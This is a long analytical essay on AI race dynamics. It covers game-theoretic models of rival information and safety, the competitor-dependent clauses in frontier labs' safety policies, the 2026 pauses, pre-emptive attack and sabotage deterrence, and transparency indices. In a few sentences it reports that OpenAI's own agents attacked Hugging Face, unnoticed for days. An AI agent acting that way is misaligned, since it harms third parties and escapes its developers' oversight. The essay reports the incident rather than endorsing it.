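- **No information.** Neither team knows any capability, even its own, so both choose the same safety and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(2*e*).
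- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability and chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*). Strong teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway.
- **Public information.** Both teams know both capabilities, so only the gap between them, Δ, matters. The weaker team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. That would earn it slightly less than *s* − Δ, while losing earns it (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore gives up if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses exactly that.

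Safety can't exceed 1, so a team chooses 1 whenever these formulas give a higher number. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster for three sets of values.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the more the teams know, the higher the risk. Under private information, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. Under public information, two strong teams also take large risks if they are close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. At a μ of 10, the risk is about 1% with private information and 10% with public information.

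When enmity and μ are both 0.5, the order changes, and public information is safer than private information. A team that can see it is behind, and doesn't much mind losing, has little reason to take risks, so the leader can be careful. With private information, a weak team can't tell whether its rival is even weaker, and it skimps on safety in case it is. At the same enmity, public information stays safer until μ reaches about 1.7.

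Armstrong and colleagues emphasise that information can be dangerous, and complete ignorance is the safest condition in their model. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to that condition, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now know roughly how capable they are, so complete ignorance would be hard to bring about, and the useful comparison for them is between private and public information.

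### What luck changes

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker side win sometimes. A side whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.5 |
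|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% |
| 20 | 88% | Almost 100% |

When decisiveness is low, cutting corners on safety does little to improve a side's chance of winning, so both sides stay careful. When it is high, either side can turn an even race into a likely win by giving up a little safety.

The effect is clearest when both sides know that they are equal. Each then does best with a safety of 2/(*e* × *m*), or 1 if that is lower, so doubling the decisiveness halves the safety. The model has no simple formula for unequal sides, but it can be solved for particular values by computer or by hand. The next table compares a known tie with a known capability gap of 0.8, both at an enmity of 0.9. Its figures were calculated from the model's equations and do not appear in the paper.

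| Decisiveness | Risk of disaster in a known tie | Risk with a known gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 6% |
| 6 | 63% | 25% |
| 20 | 89% | 24% |

At a decisiveness of 6 or 20, the race becomes safer when rivals learn that their capabilities are far apart, because the leader can take many more precautions and still expect to win. Learning that they are level makes the race more dangerous, since each side knows that giving up a little safety could decide who wins.

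Making capabilities public therefore lowers the risk in some races and raises it in others, and the overall effect depends on decisiveness. When Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all the gaps that could occur with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information if decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

Close rivals who know each other's capabilities react strongly to how much the race depends on capability rather than luck. When luck matters more, they quickly become more careful, because a small lead no longer gains them much. A side that knows only its own capability has to prepare for many possible rivals, most of them not close to it in capability, so the same change affects its choice less.

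Even when decisiveness is high, openness can add little risk. If luck plays no part, the risk under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas is about 49% for the same μ and enmity, whether information is private or public.

In a draft of the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness is more useful early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and that secrecy is safer late in it. AI is hard to place on this scale. Frontier developers mostly improve on methods they already have, which points to high decisiveness. But DeepSeek came close to the leaders with much less computing power, which suggests that a modest advantage in resources doesn't decide the race.

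### When the weaker side won't give up

A wide gap makes a race safer only if the weaker side accepts that it will probably lose. In the table above, a race with a decisiveness of 2 is completely safe when the sides are tied but carries a 6% risk when they are far apart. All of that risk comes from the weaker side. It expects to lose, so cutting safety seldom leaves it worse off, but it could still win by luck.

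The preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds a stronger version of this effect in a race that unfolds over time. In its model, two countries gradually learn about a technology and repeatedly choose whether to use it or wait until they understand it better. Using the most powerful version it can build gives a country its best chance of winning but also creates the highest risk of a disaster for both.

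If enmity is moderate, or if the weaker country has little chance of success with what it knows, the weaker country waits, and the race is safer than if the two were tied. But if enmity is high and the weaker country's technology is good enough to win with, it gambles. In that case, the risk falls if the weaker country catches up, because it can reach the same performance with a version of the technology it understands better.

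A country in this position might become more dangerous after learning the truth about its rival. If it wrongly believed the two were level, it might wait until it could use the technology safely. An accurate report that it was behind could persuade it to act at once. Evidence of a wide gap is therefore not enough to show that a race is safe, because the danger also depends on how much the weaker side minds losing and what it can do with the technology it has.

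### Uncertainty and false belief

No team in these models holds a false belief. A team with private information doesn't know its rival's capability, but it knows the range of possible values and how likely each one is. The models therefore show that a race can be safer when teams are uncertain about each other's capabilities but judge the odds correctly. They don't show that a race is safer when teams are wrong about each other.

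Armstrong and colleagues don't consider mistaken teams, but their public-information formula can illustrate what might happen if the leader misjudges the gap. In this example, enmity is 1, so the leader sets its safety equal to the gap it believes exists, while the weaker team knows the real gap and what the leader will do.

| Real gap | Gap the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
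|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Leader | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Weaker team | About 40% |

A leader that is 0.8 ahead but thinks it is only 0.2 ahead raises the risk from 20% to 80%. It gains nothing by doing so, because it would still have won with a safety level of 0.8.

If a leader makes the opposite mistake and thinks it is 0.8 ahead when it is only 0.2 ahead, it takes so many precautions that it loses. The weaker team can beat it with a safety level just under 0.6, so the risk of disaster is about 40%, half of what it would have been if the leader had known the truth. Underestimating its rival makes this leader lose the race, but it also makes a disaster less likely. The lower risk depends on the weaker team giving up only as much safety as it must to win, which requires it to know exactly what the leader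 will do.

A leader that is unsure of the gap behaves differently from one that is wrong about it. Suppose the leader has to choose its safety first and thinks that gaps of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely. A safety of 0.2 guarantees victory and is worth 0.2 to it. A safety of 0.8 wins only if the gap is 0.8, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the leader chooses 0.8. In this example, suspecting that the rival is close doesn't reduce safety unless the leader puts the chance of the smaller gap above 75%, in which case safety drops to 0.2.

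According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a 2021 version of Stafford's paper found that overestimating a rival can lead an actor to put too much into capability, which raises the risk. The 2022 draft doesn't test this, because each country in it can see exactly how much the other knows.

Competitors can also misjudge the race itself. If two equal sides with an enmity of 0.9 both think decisiveness is 20 when it is really 6, they cut their safety from 0.37 to 0.11, and the risk rises from 63% to 89%. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn in their draft that hype about rapid and certain progress could have this effect. Such hype may make a race more dangerous even if it includes no false claims about a competitor.

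They also use the missile gap to show how a state that thinks it is behind will race when capabilities are secret. But American leaders were mistaken as well as uncertain about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and they kept building their own after they learned that the United States was ahead.

### Restraint when rivals can respond

In the models with private and public information, teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other's choices. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down together, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined whether two companies that care only about profit might do so without a government making them.

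At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time.

A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a lower rate β. So when both firms advance together, both earn more, as long as no disaster happens.

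The paper compares racing with pacing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are both at the threshold advance with it at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed, and the leader may slow down or pause to let it catch up, depending on the size of the lead.

Which of these can last depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. In the simplest case, the rate of disaster is a constant, λ.

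- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so permanent pacing breaks down.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, a leader at the threshold would rather slow down for a while than keep racing, even against a rival that never slows. Pacing can last and permanent racing can't.
- Between the two values, either can last, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

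In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The danger is equivalent to a constant λ of 0.9, which is between these limits, so both racing and pacing are possible. Measured against their current rate of profit, two level firms would each earn 0.400 by pacing and 0.345 by racing, so pacing would leave both 16% better off. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340 instead of 0.345, so it won't slow down alone.

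A firm in this position needs to know both what its rival can do and what it intends to do. Two firms that knew each other's capabilities perfectly could still race because each expected the other to.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

In the basic version, firms see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag, *L*, between developing an AI model internally and releasing it. Rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases the model, which creates no profit or risk until then.

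The threat of a race can keep firms pacing. If either firm sees that the other has gone too fast, it goes at full speed from then on. With no lag, a firm gains nothing by cheating, because its rival responds at once. With a lag of *L*, the cheating firm can race unseen and build up a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L*. That lead never shrinks, because both firms go at full speed once the rival responds.

With the numbers from the earlier example and a constant λ of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400. According to the paper's formula, a firm that cheats earns 0.345 if there is no lag, 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 and 0.410 if the lag is 1. Cheating becomes worthwhile once the lag passes about 0.61. The units of time are arbitrary, so the lag can't be converted into months.

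The lag makes no difference when the danger is low, because the firms would race even if they could see everything. It also makes no difference when the danger is so high that restraint is a firm's best choice whatever its rival does. Between these levels the lag does matter, and Fudenberg and Koh argue that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR.

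Some of the paper's assumptions fit AI companies poorly. A model can be dangerous before release, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and also useful, as Anthropic's faster research showed. A company that gains from a model before releasing it has a stronger reason to race in secret than the paper allows for. But if racing in secret is dangerous, the company also has an extra reason not to do it.

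The paper also assumes that firms measure each other's progress perfectly once they see it. In practice, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro lagged about six months further behind than DeepSeek's own figures implied. If companies had agreed to slow down, a disagreement that large could make one of them think the other had cheated. Under the paper's simplest threat, in which a firm never slows down again after seeing a violation, one false alarm would start a permanent race. Accurate measurement may therefore matter as much as prompt disclosure.

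### Which conclusions survive a change of assumptions?

| Model | What competitors choose | How the outcome depends on luck | Effect of knowing more about a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety, once | The highest score always wins | Usually more dangerous, but safer if enmity and μ are low |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Safety, once | The highest score wins more often | Safer unless decisiveness is high |
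| Stafford and colleagues | When to use the technology, and which version | Learning, success and disaster are all uncertain | Not studied, because each side always knows |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed, continuously | Only the timing of a disaster is uncertain | Makes restraint easier if the danger is moderate |

Information about rivals does not always make a race more dangerous. The claim that it does can fail even in the model it came from, and it fails more often once luck plays a part. When competitors can respond to one another, information also lets each check that the other is holding back, which is not possible in a one-off choice. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

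The idea that a close race is the most dangerous kind is somewhat more accurate. It is true when decisiveness is high and the weaker side has little hope, but not when luck gives the weaker side a real chance or when that side is capable and desperate. Fudenberg and Koh add that two evenly matched firms can settle into pacing, which a leader far above the safety threshold may refuse to do.

In all three models that include enmity, the desire for a rival to fail, reducing it lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. The nearest equivalent in Fudenberg and Koh is β, the harm that a rival's progress does to a firm's profits, but it works differently. When the rate of disaster is constant, a higher β makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger, because racing together becomes less profitable.

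Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which the loser, not just the winner, can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, whatever the competitors know, because each side bears the burden of its own precautions but gets less of the benefit. This version seems closer to AI development, where a company can cause an accident without having the best model.

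What competitors know is also a fixed assumption in all four models. Real companies and governments decide what to reveal, and by Fearon's argument they have reasons to exaggerate or conceal their capabilities. A company that expects openness to calm its rivals may want to appear further ahead than it is, and one that fears provoking them may want to appear further behind. If its rivals see through this, they still don't know its true position, so the situation resembles private information. If they are fooled, they hold a false belief, which quadrupled the risk in the illustration with a real gap of 0.8.

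## How do estimates of rivals enter decisions to race, pause or attack?

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each take competitors into account. A company's belief about a rival can therefore change how carefully it develops its own AI, as in the formal models of races. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage might go further and attack before that happens.

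### What the companies' rules require

Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made some commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this duty lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy sets no number of months for a significant lead.

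Another commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. Anthropic must then match their precautions, and delay until it does. This evidence could be hard to collect even if every competitor is careful. Suppose there are four competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. Its chance of getting strong evidence about all four is only 41%.

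Anthropic concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether these conditions hold, and will have to use its best judgement.

Anthropic also has to judge its own models before either commitment applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9 times is close to the second threshold, though the policy uses a different baseline. The policy also says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, so its lead isn't the only possible reason for a pause.

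OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism.

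Under a less prominent passage in the same framework, OpenAI's internal safety group should consider other companies' models, and any public evidence of their safeguards, when it decides whether OpenAI's own safeguards are sufficient. This passage doesn't require rigorous confirmation, so a mistaken belief about a competitor could more easily affect this decision.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It says the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

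Doubt about competitors has opposite effects under the Anthropic and OpenAI clauses. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead, so the clause doesn't require a delay when it is unsure. OpenAI may not relax its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival is less careful.

### Why make safety depend on rivals?

Anthropic's main reason is that overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen.

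GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to announce that a model had reached a higher level of capability, because the announcement could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The policy could therefore have misled outsiders about Anthropic's models. The new policy weakens that incentive but gives Anthropic one to underestimate its lead, since it has no duty to wait for rivals if it thinks they are close.

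Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who pushed for the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he accepts that the company had led people to believe it was binding itself to pause even if others didn't. A reader on LessWrong replied that making an unconditional policy conditional is a massive change, and that the old policy could have stated the condition directly.

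A company that promises to pause at a certain level of capability has to measure its own model, which is already hard. If the promise depends on its lead over rivals, the company also has to measure models it may never have seen.

### How often would a company get it wrong?

In an invented example, a company will pause if it estimates that it is at least four months ahead of its rival. Its true lead is six months, but its estimates have a standard error of three months, so about two thirds of them fall within three months of the truth. An estimate three months too low would put the lead below four months, and the company might not pause. Errors of this size are plausible, because two estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed American models differed by six months.

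The company should pause, but it will carry on if it underestimates its lead by more than two months. With normally distributed errors, this happens about 25% of the time. If its lead is actually two months, it will wrongly pause just as often.

A company could also insist on being 90% sure that its lead is at least four months, which is one way to interpret a phrase like "clear evidence". If it has no other information and its estimate has a standard error of three months, it would pause only if it estimated its lead at about 7.8 months or more.

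| Rule for pausing | Standard error | Wrongly carries on (true lead 6 months) | Wrongly pauses (true lead 2 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated lead of at least 4 months | 3 months | 25% | 25% |
| Estimated lead of at least 4 months | 1.5 months | 9% | 9% |
| 90% sure of at least 4 months | 3 months | 73% | 3% |
| 90% sure of at least 4 months | 1.5 months | 48% | Under 1% |

Under the stricter rule, a company with a six-month lead usually carries on, even though its lead is longer than it requires. Halving the error in its estimate makes it carry on less often, but still almost half the time. How much proof the company demands therefore matters at least as much as how accurate its estimate is.

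A pause can also end too soon. Suppose the company uses the simpler rule, loses a month of its lead for every month it pauses, and makes a new estimate each month. With perfect information, it would pause for two months, until its lead had fallen to four months. If its estimates have a standard error of three months, it completes the two-month pause only 47% of the time when the errors are independent, or 63% when the error is the same each month.

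These figures assume honest errors. A company that doesn't want to pause may prefer whichever benchmark makes its competitors look closest, and would then pause even less often.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses that companies announced in 2026 had more to do with their own models than with a measured lead over rivals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave two main reasons for slowing down. The company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking skill in its framework. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at a task) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

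OpenAI reported that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. OpenAI didn't mention any estimate of its lead in the announcement, although it presumably had one.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that he felt an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. A company that expects others to build equally dangerous models soon could take this as a reason to share its safety methods or to avoid slowing down for long.

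OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and testing of its most capable models. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was still pacing its work and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

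These pauses show that a company can slow down without being sure it is ahead. But they were short or partial, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if slowing down would put it a year behind.

### The argument over slowing down together

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which a company can do without knowing anything about its competitors. To coordinate their pace, companies must be able to tell whether the others are keeping to the agreed pace.

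ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Altman agreed with Amodei's call to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, which suggests he thought companies could manage without knowing what their rivals were doing.

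President Trump refused, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* reports a similar promise on 29 September. In June, Trump had claimed a big lead over China. By Amodei's reasoning, that lead would give the United States room to be careful, but Trump did not draw that conclusion. David Sacks saw a lead of only months as a reason to hurry. If a large lead and a small one both count as reasons to carry on, a better estimate of the lead won't change the policy.

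Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, returned to the subject on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei presented proposals for legislation on the pace of AI development. They complained that OpenAI had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that they cited the competitive disadvantage from the September pause as a reason for common standards.

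Under their proposal, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed agreed capability thresholds. A company's duties would then depend on its own model instead of its guess about a rival's, but it would still have to trust its rivals to report their models honestly. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that Pachocki admitted this measure is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

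### Why a state might attack too early

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue, without defending these assumptions, that anyone who accepts them should also expect other countries to try to stop the American project.

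An advantage in AI would be decisive only if it removed an opponent's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that saw this coming would have a strong reason to act before it lost that ability. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the conflict limited. Having these limited options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker might expect a milder response.

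A country that attacked to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through superintelligence would have to act before the rival built it. If the country could still protect itself afterward, the advantage wouldn't be decisive. So the country can't wait for proof and has to rely on a forecast.

In an invented example, a rational government values the loss from a rival's decisive advantage at 100 and the loss from attacking at 20, and an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the rival's project. If the government believes the rival is about to succeed with probability *q*, attacking reduces the expected loss from the rival's advantage by 0.5 × *q* × 100. This is more than 20 when *q* is above 40%, so a government with an estimate that high would attack even if the project were actually harmless.

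The government starts with a *q* of 10%. It then receives a warning that appears 80% of the time when a breakthrough is near and 10% of the time when one isn't. In 100 such situations, there would be eight correct warnings and nine false ones, so *q* rises to 8/17, or 47%. The government attacks, although the warning is more likely to be false than true. If attacking meant a loss of 30 instead of 20, *q* would have to exceed 60%, and the government would wait for more evidence.

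Governments sometimes attack to prevent a threat that doesn't exist, as in Iraq in 2003. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and attacking the United States or China would be far more dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman name three situations in which a country could race without much risk of provoking a war. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, although the argument for racing assumes that they do. The country might keep its project secret, although Katzke and Futerman think this is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might believe they could still win the race.

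In the last of these, a close race discourages attack, since a country that expects to win the race has less reason to start a war. But in some of the formal models, competitors take the fewest precautions when the race is close. Evidence that a rival has fallen far behind could therefore make an accident less likely and a war more likely.

### Would the advantage be real?

The case for attacking early is much weaker if superintelligence couldn't defeat a nuclear power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that it couldn't reliably do this, because nobody could test an attack on an opponent's entire nuclear force in advance, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and systems disconnected from any network. He worries more that AI will help small groups build biological or chemical weapons.

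If Fearon is right, a country that attacked to stop a rival from escaping nuclear deterrence would be acting on a false forecast. Such a forecast could still prompt an attack. Brundage warns in the same collection that a government could feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

Karl Mueller sets out three ways to discourage such an attack. A country can protect or hide its AI facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by being open or sharing technology. Hiding a facility also hides evidence that might reassure a rival. A threat to retaliate is weaker against a covert cyberattack or the sabotage of a laboratory, because the country may never learn for certain who was responsible.

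Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could shorten the period of uncertainty that worries her, but Brundage thinks speed itself makes companies and countries careless. Kreps's argument depends on the race staying open, which is doubtful because competitors usually have more to hide as a race gets tighter.

### A race that nobody wants

Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that both hold back and races only because it thinks the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how one state might value each outcome.

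| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

On these figures, the state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If being left behind is much worse, say −8 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 90%. A slight suspicion that the rival has a secret programme is then enough to start a race, even if the programme doesn't exist and both governments would rather hold back.

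Katzke and Futerman are fairly hopeful that countries could remove such doubts through verification, checking each other's conduct without relying on trust. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from ordinary civilian AI and to stand apart from the rest of the economy, as the weapons covered by successful past agreements did. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as distinct hardware.

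The evidence from 2026 favours Vaynman and Volpe on this point. Anthropic's research accelerated while the company was also selling products, and outsiders needed access to its internal data to measure the change. A foreign government could see a large data centre, but would have had trouble telling whether the models inside it were serving customers or designing their successors.

### Can sabotage deter a race?

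Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of sabotage could keep countries from racing. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would disable the project, and because each country expects this, none would try.

A rival might escalate from spying to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and physically attack data centres only if these failed. Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend making these steps clear in advance and building data centres away from cities, to make a wider war less likely. They think the threat of sabotage already exists because AI projects are vulnerable to many kinds of it.

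Deterrence of this kind works only if countries can see one another's progress. If a rival notices a dangerous project too late, sabotage is useless. If it mistakes an ordinary project for a dangerous one, it sabotages a country that was holding back and gives that country less reason to continue holding back. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is much harder than the proposal assumes. Counting chips and data centres wouldn't have revealed how good DeepSeek's R1 was, and a sudden improvement in methods might leave no visible trace.

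One possible reply is that saboteurs don't need precise measurements. Spoiling a training run by mistake would do far less harm than starting a war by mistake, so a country could tolerate some false alarms, and spies might learn much more from researchers' messages than satellites could learn from buildings. Brundage's view that companies can't keep out sophisticated state attackers supports this. But a company that improves its security, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, makes its progress harder for rivals to see and its models harder to sabotage. Better protection against theft could therefore weaken this kind of deterrence.

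Governments could also mistake accidents for sabotage. OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If a similar break-in had hit a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, the Chinese government might well have blamed the American government, which couldn't have explained what had happened until OpenAI worked it out.

### What players do in simulated races

No country is known to have attacked another's AI project to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage, so researchers have to rely partly on games. In the role-playing sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, races between the players were destabilising, and cybersecurity was often critical to who developed what. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them robust. They often deceived one another, so suspicions of cheating were often realistic.

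The games didn't compare well-informed players with badly informed ones, so they can't show how much of the instability came from poor information. Players also faced no real consequences for starting a war. A better test of whether more accurate estimates lead to more restraint would give some groups accurate reports about their rivals and others misleading ones.

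## What has disclosure by AI companies revealed?

AI companies publish system cards, risk reports and figures on their own use of AI. Rivals and governments could replace some of their guesses with this material if the companies disclose enough and report it accurately.

### How much do companies publish?

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information.

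*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the index's method changed between editions. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which revealed new information on about 17 indicators per company. In 2025 they rewrote many of the indicators and made some harder to satisfy.

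| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall in 2025 is therefore an imprecise measure of any decline in openness. That edition also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

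Falling participation is a clearer sign of decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with only 30% of those contacted in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing particular information. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

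A high disclosure score doesn't necessarily help anyone judge a rival's strength. IBM got the record score of 95, but it isn't a frontier developer. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba averaged 36. Only four of the 2025 indicators deal directly with capabilities, and no company satisfied the one on how far the training data overlap with the test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much of a good test score comes from memorization.

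### What disappeared after GPT-4

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, training compute and mix of training data. The company's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left all of these out, citing competition and safety. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave GPT-4 full marks for disclosing capabilities, 20% for data and 14% for computing power.

Other companies now withhold similar information. In the 2025 edition, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing information about their models, including size and design.

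Outsiders can still test a public model and reasonably estimate what it can do today, but its prospects are harder to judge. If two companies have equally good models but one used a tenth of the computing power, that company could probably improve faster with the same chips. A competitor who sees only the test scores would think the two companies were level.

### What the law requires

Maheshwari and colleagues compare California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. All three require frontier developers to plan for the risks of using models internally and to write reports on those risks. The EU code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way.

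| Rules | What the public sees | What officials also receive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of internal-use risks, and critical incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Reports on internal-use risks, and safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed | The full framework and model reports, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

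These laws do little to correct a competitor's estimate, because most of the information about internal models goes to officials. Officials may also get it late. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, a period short enough to fall between two quarterly summaries. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model.

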